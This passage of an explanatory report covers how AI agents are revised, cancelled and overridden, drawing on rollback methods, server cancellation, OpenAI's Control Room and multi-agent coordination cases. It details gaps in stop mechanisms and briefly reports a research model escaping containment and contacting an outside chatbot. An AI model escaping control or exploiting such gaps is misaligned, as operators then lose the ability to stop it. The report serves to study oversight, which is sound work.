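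Zhai and colleagues use the four classes in a procedure they call the Revision Absorber. When a new instruction arrives, the procedure goes through the agent's past actions in order, skipping the idempotent and reversible ones. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the others still fits the revised goal. If action i is the first that doesn't fit, the agent returns to the point just before it, k = i − 1. The agent then reverses or compensates for every action after that point, cuts its context back to the same point and plans again.

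Suppose an agent at an electricity company is scheduling power line repairs for Tuesday. After the agent has taken six steps, the operator moves the repairs to Thursday.

| Step | Action | Class | Fits the new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the line's maintenance record | Idempotent | Not checked |
| 2 | Write a draft work plan, dated Tuesday | Reversible | Not checked |
| 3 | Order a replacement insulator | Compensable | Yes |
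| 4 | Email customers about a power cut on Tuesday | Compensable | No |
| 5 | Save a crew rota for Tuesday | Reversible | Not checked |
| 6 | Book a crane for Tuesday | Compensable | Not checked |

The scan passes step 3 because the crew will still need the insulator, then stops at step 4, so the agent returns to the end of step 3. It sends customers a correction, deletes the rota, cancels the crane and replans the remaining steps for Thursday.

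To compare this with going back further, suppose each discarded step adds 1 penalty point, correcting the emails adds 2, deleting a file 1, cancelling the crane 4 and cancelling the insulator 5. Returning to the end of step 3 gives a total of 10 points, 7 for the remedies and 3 for the discarded steps. Returning to the end of step 2 also means cancelling the insulator and discarding one more step, which brings the total to 16. Starting from scratch gives a total of 19.

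Zhai and colleagues prove that the earliest conflict is always the best place to return to, under three assumptions:

1. A stretch of past work fits the new goal exactly when all its compensable and irreversible actions do.
2. Going back further never makes the remedies cheaper.
3. Going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

The proof is short. The agent can't keep the conflicting action, so it must return to a point before that action, and returning to the nearest such point takes no more work than returning to any other.

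The example breaks the first assumption. The draft from step 2 still says Tuesday, but the procedure never checks it because the agent could delete it at any time. Zhai and colleagues expect the model to correct such details when it plans again. It may, but an old date in a draft is much like an old starting point in a map form. The second assumption fails if one supplier provides both the crane and the insulator and lets customers cancel a whole order without charge.

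The proof also covers only plans in which the agent undoes everything after a certain point. If, between steps 4 and 6, the agent had hired a traffic warden who was available on either day, the procedure would cancel the warden and the agent would have to hire one again. Undoing only the conflicting actions would avoid this, but the software would then have to work out which later steps depended on them.

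The order of the remedies matters too. The published algorithm undoes actions in the order the agent took them. This rarely causes trouble with emails, but it could be disastrous on a power line. Before a crew starts work, operators disconnect the line at both ends and then earth it so that it can't become live by accident. To restore power, they have to remove the earth connection first. Undoing the steps in their original order would reconnect the line while it was still earthed and cause a short circuit.

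### What the rollback saves

Zhai and colleagues tested the procedure on StreamBench, which has three tasks: organising an event, arranging a trip, and writing and publishing a report. The agent used the DeepSeek-V3 model and simulated tools, so no email or payment was real. A second copy of the same model scored each result from 1 to 5. The main experiment had 1,008 runs, 144 for each of seven methods. The table includes five of these methods.

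| Method | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal known from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117 |
| Continue with the new goal, undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |

A full restart discarded 14.6 times as many steps as the Revision Absorber, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. But the 14.6 figure largely reflects the design of the test. Each new instruction arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the Revision Absorber had about one step to discard, while a restart had to discard them all.

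The researchers also varied when the instruction arrived, using a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the instruction came after the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions, the procedure discarded 2.1 steps and a restart discarded 7.7, so the procedure's advantage shrank to less than fourfold. That still helps if each step takes minutes or costs money, but the procedure doesn't save computation, because the restart used fewer tokens.

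Undoing earlier work helped most when the new instruction imposed a limit, such as a lower budget. In those cases, quality was 2.72 with the Revision Absorber and 1.92 when the agent carried on. When the instruction only added something, carrying on worked just as well (3.63 against 3.60).

The results were weaker with Claude Haiku 4.5. The Revision Absorber scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the instruction (2.08), and a restart scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the method requires an agent that can plan well after a rollback. Stronger models probably can, but a company that adopts the method should test it with its own model and compare it with a plain restart.

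### Work that continues after an abort

Even after an agent has switched goals, the servers running its model may still be working on the old one. A server first reads the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. As it reads, it stores intermediate results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again.

In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested what happens when a program cancels a request to vLLM, an open-source server for language models. Across 18 cancelled requests, users received a total of 170 more tokens of the old answers, about nine per request, because those tokens were already in a queue. In another test, the server was still reading a long prompt, and the replacement request waited 3.21 seconds until the server reached a point where it could switch.

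Although nine stray tokens are harmless in a chat, they are enough to complete a command such as "open breaker 12", which the agent's software might then carry out.

The NVIDIA system, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a piece of work a version number. A request can still occupy memory and processors after its version has lost permission to affect anything. When the agent's software replaces version e with version e + 1, the server goes through five stages:

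1. *Advance* transfers authority to the new version. The server now rejects all output from the old one, including tokens that are already in a queue.
2. *Fence* limits the old version's remaining work. The processors start nothing new for it and stop at the next safe point.
3. *Align* identifies the stored results that the new version can reuse. These cover the opening text that both prompts share, as far as the old version has finished processing it.
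4. *Resume* starts the new version from those results.
5. *Reclaim* frees the old version's memory while the new one is already running.

The old version must stop writing to the stored results before the server reuses them, or leftover work could corrupt the new answer. The server frees memory last because the new version doesn't have to wait for that step.

Cancelling and restarting normally takes T_tail + T_full, the time for the old work to reach a stopping point plus the time to read the whole new prompt. RETIRE takes T_safe + T_align + T_suffix, the times to reach a safe point, check the stored results and read only the changed text. In the long-prompt test, fencing cut the 3.21 seconds to 0.13. The whole change, including the new version's own work, still took 9.9 seconds, down from 14.6.

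In a smaller test, the old and new prompts shared 90 per cent of about 8,000 tokens. The first token of the new answer arrived after 0.95 seconds instead of 1.13, a difference few users would notice. The median reduction across pairs of runs was 17.1 per cent. RETIRE was within 2 per cent of the existing method when the server still had all the shared text in its ordinary cache and the new request came immediately.

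The benefit is much larger when the user changes the goal again before the server has cleared the last version. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of real interruptions to coding agents from the busiest two minutes of a month, which had 24 changes in three bursts. With ordinary cancellation, up to 22 abandoned versions ran at once and produced about 40,500 unwanted tokens, and only three of the nine final versions made any progress. With RETIRE, all nine made progress and no unwanted tokens got out. This is the hardest case, but an operator trying to correct an agent during an incident may well send several instructions in quick succession.

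RETIRE covers only the model's own work. It can discard an obsolete instruction to send an email before the software that runs the agent receives it, but it cannot recall the email afterwards. Zhang and colleagues leave external actions to that software.

### Thirty-five seconds, plus the time to decide

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads in the company's research infrastructure and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company repeats the figure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026.

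A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. A job has to request the use of a model repeatedly, and the server checks its permission each time. To stop it, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the server refuses the next request. A cache of earlier permissions delays the stop, which OpenAI hopes to make immediate.

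This figure isn't directly comparable with NVIDIA's, because the 3.21 seconds came from one server in a laboratory test, while 35 seconds is the upper limit for a large research network. Still, 35 seconds is long enough for a model to produce another 1,200 to 1,600 tokens at the writing speeds that Long and colleagues cite for coding agents. In Virginia in 2024, most of the lost load disconnected in less than half that time.

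If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it is working again. This is a sensible default in a research laboratory, where a false stop means losing some work. An agent that controls a battery or a traffic signal would need a safe setting to fall back on, because the same rule would cut off its model whenever the stopping system broke down.

The accounts differ on how much the system covers. According to OpenAI's page, it covers every research workload that runs a model. 凤凰网 reports that it covers all research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI is extending it to the rest. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate arrangements.

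The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, under a rule from August 2026, OpenAI stops a suspicious process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If staff used all 30 minutes, the 35 seconds would be about 2 per cent of the total delay.

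An incident on 20 September shows how much longer stopping an agent can take. A research model found a way out of its restricted network and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A faster stop command would have made no difference, because the shutdown failed and nobody noticed for hours. Operators also need confirmation that a stop has worked.

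### Tools that finish after the agent has stopped

If the server refuses further requests, the model can't write anything more, but a program the agent has already started can go on copying files or sending commands because it doesn't need more output from the model.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, handle the cancellation of a run. Khan started a tool, cancelled the run, and checked whether the tool's effect still occurred after the framework had reported the cancellation. The tests used small scripted programs without a language model, so the results reflect the frameworks and not any model's judgement.

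In all six frameworks Khan tested, a tool kept running after cancellation. In the five frameworks written in Python, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a common way to run a slow task without holding up the rest of a program. In three of those five, Khan also tested tools that Python can interrupt, and those stopped properly. An operator who presses "cancel" usually can't know which kind of tool is running.

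The frameworks varied more in how they handled time limits. With three of them, the program reported that time had run out, but the tool still took effect afterwards. A fourth kept the user waiting past the deadline until the tool finished. OpenAI's SDK did not allow a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt, which is inconvenient but warns the developer in advance.

Approval requests had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before a sensitive action, but the pause stops only the branch that asked for it. In 1,000 random workflows that Khan generated in LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request went ahead during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. A person who refuses permission may therefore be too late to stop a parallel action. In more realistic customer-service tasks,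 the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise unless someone provoked it.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action affecting the world must pass through. Once a run is cancelled, the gate blocks all further actions from it. In the tests, it blocked every failure of this kind and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if the agent has no other way to reach the equipment. For example, if a battery controller also accepted commands from an engineer's laptop, there would be a way around the gate.

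### Agents that other agents have started

Language-model agents increasingly delegate parts of a task to other agents, and a stop command then has to reach all of them. The evidence above covers single agents, their tools and the servers behind them, so it is only indirect evidence about delegation. If a framework can lose track of a tool it started, it could presumably also lose track of an agent, which can run for longer and start more agents.

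Suppose an agent starts three others and each of those starts three more, making twelve below the first. If each agent passes a stop command on to those it started, and each link works 95 per cent of the time, all twelve stop only about 54 per cent of the time (0.95^12). A failure near the top is worse, because it leaves a whole branch running. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In a group that size, a stop command that reached 95 per cent of the agents would leave 35 running.

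A central list of all the agents in a task would avoid the long chains. RETIRE has something similar called a scope, which is a set of requests that the server replaces together. Zhang and colleagues showed that one command could retire a version spread over several processors. But the agent's software decides what belongs to the scope, so the server can't stop an unlisted request. Control Room works by job number, which should cover helpers that run under the same job. It couldn't reach a helper that an agent starts on another company's service.

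A list of helpers can also be out of date by the time the operator uses it. If an agent starts a helper just after the software has read the list, that helper keeps running after the stop. The software should therefore block new helpers before it stops the existing ones, much as RETIRE withdraws authority before it clears anything up.

Another option is to let each agent continue only for a short time before it has to ask permission again. This doesn't rely on a message getting through. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long tasks, which uses regular check-ins in a similar way. After a cancellation, a tool that checked in received the notice and changed nothing, while the same tool without check-ins finished its work.

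When agents run on permission that expires, how quickly they all stop depends on who renews it. If one central system renews every agent's permission for 35 seconds at a time, every agent stops within 35 seconds of the last renewal. If each agent's permission is instead renewed by the agent that started it, the delays add up. The first agent could renew its helper's permission just before its own runs out, and the helper could do the same for the next, so an agent two levels down might continue for 105 seconds.

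A change of goal is harder to pass on to other agents than an order to stop. In the repair example, the first agent might have told one helper to book a crane for Tuesday and another to find a crew of four. When the repair moves to Thursday, the helper booking the crane needs a new instruction, but the one finding the crew may not. The agent that divided up the work has to work out what the change means for each helper, and the helpers may have saved the old instructions in their notes.

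Version numbers could help here as well. If every task and result had its goal's version number, the first agent could reject a crane booking made under the old goal. It would still have to cancel the crane, because rejecting the result doesn't undo the booking.

An operator can test a system's stop command before relying on it. The operator could have an agent start several layers of harmless helpers that write the time to a log every second, then stop the first agent and check when the last entry appears.

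## What overriding one agent does to the others

Giving one agent a new goal can leave the group worse off, even when the operator has picked the right agent, the goal is sensible and the agent obeys. This is because the other agents carry on with plans that depended on its old behaviour.

Suppose two robots are carrying a long pipe towards a pillar. If both pass the pillar on the left, they earn 10 points. If both pass on the right, which is slightly longer, they earn 8. If they go different ways, they drop the pipe and lose 50. Both are heading left when an operator redirects only robot 1 to the right. Robot 2 keeps going left, so they lose 50 points instead of earning 10, although they would have earned 8 if the operator had redirected both.

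Suppose a spill reduces the value of the left-hand route to 4 points, so that the operator has good reason to send both robots right. The two commands travel separately, and each arrives with probability p. The expected result is 8p² + 4(1 − p)² − 50 × 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.95, this is about 2.5, less than the 4 points from doing nothing. The commands are worth sending only if p is above about 96.4 per cent. If losses are independent, sending each command three times would raise p to 99.99 per cent and the expected result to almost 8.

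Robot 2 might also notice the turn and follow. But if robot 1 reacts to its partner in the same way, it turns back left while robot 2 turns right, and they still drop the pipe. Agents that are still learning can adapt to a neighbour's overrides more slowly but with equally bad results, as the car behind Adam's did on the narrow road.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The planes had been on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet. Both had TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision is close. Pilots call this instruction a resolution advisory. When two aircraft both have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other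 tells its crew to descend.

Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units warn their crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet |
| 36 | As that message ends, TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
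| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

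The controller's instruction was an ordinary remedy, but it came too late. According to BFU, it would have kept the aircraft the required distance apart if it had come a minute earlier. Even so late, it might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The aircraft met about 1,100 feet below their starting height, so if only one had descended along the same path, it would have passed safely, roughly that far beneath the other.

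The controller could not see the advisories. TCAS could send them to the ground, but nobody had activated that function. The radar screen did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The controller was also working alone at two screens while technicians modified the system. Their work had disabled the visual warning of conflicts and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had noticed the danger, tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

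After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, the controller considered the problem solved and turned to a third aircraft. The controller could tell from the descent that the overridden aircraft had obeyed, but not what the other one was doing.

TCAS could also reverse both advisories when a crew flew against its advice, but only if several conditions held. One was that the aircraft had already exchanged vertical positions by more than 100 feet. The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the device less. Over Überlingen the two aircraft descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, and TCAS did not reverse the advisories.

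### Which instruction takes precedence

The Tupolev's crew had contradictory guidance. Their flight manual described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory. International procedures left pilots to use their "best judgement", although training guidance from 1997 recommended following TCAS if it conflicted with the controller. Controllers had to leave an aircraft's path alone once its pilot reported an advisory, but this rule had no effect until the controller heard the report.

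The same conflict had caused a near miss over Japan in January 2001, which injured passengers and crew. In August 2002, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, urged governments in a letter, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), to make sure that crews followed advisories even against a controller's instructions. (ACAS is the international name for this type of system.) BFU recommended a binding requirement that October. The amended procedures came in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004).

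Under the amended rule, a pilot must follow the advisory immediately, even if the controller orders something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO ranks warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground above TCAS, so the strict order of priority is these warnings, then TCAS, then the controller.

ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for the rule. The controller may not know about the advisory, and the two aircraft's advisories are designed to work as a pair. FlightGlobal adds that TCAS updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar. A crew that ignores its advisory also limits the choices of the other aircraft's TCAS unit. According to ICAO, that unit is then less effective than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS.

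So the rule gives precedence to the instruction that takes both aircraft into account. For these few seconds, TCAS has better information than the controller and coordinates both sides of the encounter. The relay or trained policy in a single battery usually has neither advantage, and an operator who sees the whole grid may well be better placed to decide. The rule therefore doesn't show that automation should generally outrank an operator.

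### Waiting for a group to settle

When no collision is imminent, an operator can sometimes get a better result by delaying a command. A swarm that has just received a command may improve if left alone, because its members need time to agree with one another. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for this effect. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, is the time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers.

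Suppose a swarm is spreading out under an order to keep 10 metres between neighbours, and the gap after t seconds is 10(1 − e^(−t/10)) metres. The operator now wants 5 metres instead. If the new order goes out at the start, the robots slow down as they approach the new distance and take about 39 seconds to come within 10 centimetres of it. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the robots are already 5.03 metres apart and only have to stay there. If the operator waits 20 seconds, they have overshot to 8.6 metres, and the whole manoeuvre takes 56 seconds, including the wait. Waiting therefore helps only up to a point, and the best moment depends on how the group moves.

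In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. The operator could stop the robots, give them a direction, or tell them to keep a suitable distance from their neighbours.

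Each robot misread a new direction by a random amount. It then corrected itself by repeatedly averaging its direction with those of its neighbours, until connected robots moved the same way. Every new direction brought the errors back and restarted the averaging.

Each person played under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the robots' positions took 10 seconds to reach the screen. The third had the same delays plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

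| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands issued | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is an eigenvalue of the graph that links neighbouring robots, and a higher value means the swarm is harder to split. The delay made people wait for results before issuing more commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues interpret this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

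The evidence is stronger for cohesion than for task performance. People found the most targets when there was no delay, which was also when they issued the most commands and the swarm was least connected. The delay encouraged patience but also left people working with old information. An experiment that made people wait while showing them current positions would separate these effects. People who often ordered the robots to adjust their spacing covered more ground, while those who rarely did so had swarms that agreed on a direction more often, but both groups found similar numbers of targets.

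Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, later proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to act. They suggest that software should calculate this moment, because people have a limited ability to estimate it. However, in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to approximate the best timing, and displays showing the swarm's progress towards agreement could help them.

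Operators still need to intervene sometimes. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a swarm needed human guidance through spaces with many obstacles and narrow passages, but did worse when people controlled it so much that its own algorithm could not work.

### Taking one robot out of a team

An override can also harm a group by leaving the other agents with more work. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, simulated teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots dismantling nuclear facilities. Their tasks were mapping an area, locating radiation, moving barrels and connecting equipment to power. Either a central planner assigned the tasks, or the robots bid for them and each task went to the robot with the lowest estimated chance of failure.

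The simulated operator did nothing, collaborated by steering a robot through its assigned task, or intervened by taking a robot away for some other purpose. When the operator intervened, the robot's task failed and the team had to reassign it. Two ways of assigning tasks, three kinds of human involvement and four team sizes gave 24 conditions, each run 40 times.

A robot's chance of failing a task was (accumulated radiation dose + task difficulty)/200. For example, a robot with a dose of 40 would fail a task of difficulty 60 half the time. Collaboration cut the difficulty to a third, which would lower this robot's chance of failure to 30 per cent. Each run had nine requests of two or three tasks, but two requests could never succeed because the planner had no plan for them. The table shows how many of the other seven the smallest and largest teams completed on average.

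| Team | No human | Collaboration | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 robots, central planner | 5.85 | 6.37 | 3.85 |
| 4 robots, bidding | 5.85 | 6.45 | 4.63 |
| 10 robots, central planner | 6.45 | 6.88 | 6.20 |
| 10 robots, bidding | 6.32 | 6.60 | 6.10 |

Averaged over all team sizes, collaboration shortened the completion time by about 21 seconds and intervention lengthened it by about 43. The direction of both effects was expected, because the researchers had defined collaboration as making a task easier and intervention as making a task fail.

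An override does less damage to a team with spare capacity. Under the central planner, intervention caused about eight extra failed tasks per run in both the smallest team, which had four robots, and the largest, which had ten. The team of four completed two fewer requests as a result, while the team of ten lost only a quarter of a request because other robots could take over the abandoned work. But each task those robots take on adds to their radiation dose. Every additional 10 units raises a robot's chance of failing each later task by 5 percentage points, and at 100 units the robot has to retire.

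Bolarinwa and colleagues recommend avoiding human intervention where possible. Their simulation only weakly supports applying that advice to safety overrides, because it counts the task the robot abandons but not the benefit of what the operator needed it to do. If the operator took the robot off its task to keep it from crushing a cable, the simulation would record only a failure. It also leaves out the operator's mistakes and workload. Its results are more useful for deciding how many spare robots a team needs than for deciding whether to intervene.

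### Group commands, warnings, previews and delays

The most direct way to avoid a mismatch is to override every affected agent together. The operator of the two pipe carriers could ask both to confirm the new route, then tell them to switch at the same moment. If either confirmation is missing, neither carrier should turn. They could still separate if one misses the command to switch, but the risk is smaller than with two independent commands.

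Deciding which agents belong to the group is harder. RETIRE's scope is a list of requests that software drew up in advance, but physical effects spread to agents that no list connects. If PJM's explanation is right, the second wave of disconnections in Virginia involved sites that reacted only to the high voltage the first wave had caused. Overriding too large a group interrupts agents that were working well. Commanding all the agents simultaneously can also cause a new disturbance. If an operator tells a hundred batteries to stop discharging at once, the grid loses all their power in the same second, so they may have to stop in stages.

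If the other agents can adjust on their own, it may be enough to inform them. When an operator holds signal 4 at red, signals 3 and 5 could receive this as an input and hold cars back. This keeps most of the group working, but it only helps if the agents have learned how to use the message. The message should also be sent automatically. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its descent, and the controller missed the report. In 2004 BFU recommended developing an automatic link that sends advisories to controllers. Such a link could not have prevented the controller's first instruction, which ended just as the advisories began, but it might have prevented the second one seven seconds later if the controller had noticed the advisory.

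A preview can reveal a mismatch before the command goes out. The operator tries the command on a simulated copy of the group, including the other agents' reactions, and sends it only if the joint result is acceptable. The predictive display in the swarm experiment showed only where the robots would be when the next command arrived, not what the command would do to them. A full preview requires a good model of every relevant agent. A simulator in Zurich that left out TCAS would have shown the Tupolev descending safely beneath a Boeing in level flight.

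Delay requires the least equipment and suits a group that is still settling after an earlier command. It is the wrong choice when the group is settling into a harmful pattern, such as the queue that blocks junction 3.

Confirming, warning and previewing also take time, and an immediate stop is better if the expected loss during that time exceeds the benefit of coordination. In the pipe example, suppose the robots can put the pipe down together at once, which is worth 0, and that each second on the left-hand route now carries an expected loss of c points. Taking T seconds to move both robots to the right is worth 8 − cT. If c is 1, the operator has up to 8 seconds to coordinate the change. If c is 20, the operator has only 0.4 seconds and should stop both robots immediately.

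Stopping only one robot would still drop the pipe, but that can be the right decision if a person is standing in the robot's path, because an injury is far worse than a broken pipe. An operator shouldn't have to wait for robot 2's confirmation or a simulation before preventing the injury. The designer can reduce the damage by making robot 2 stop whenever it detects that its partner has stopped.

Some agents have no safe way to stop. An aircraft must keep flying, and a battery that disconnects may deepen a power shortage. Designers of such agents have to settle the whole group's emergency response in advance, as they did with TCAS, and make sure that a later command to one member cannot undo it.
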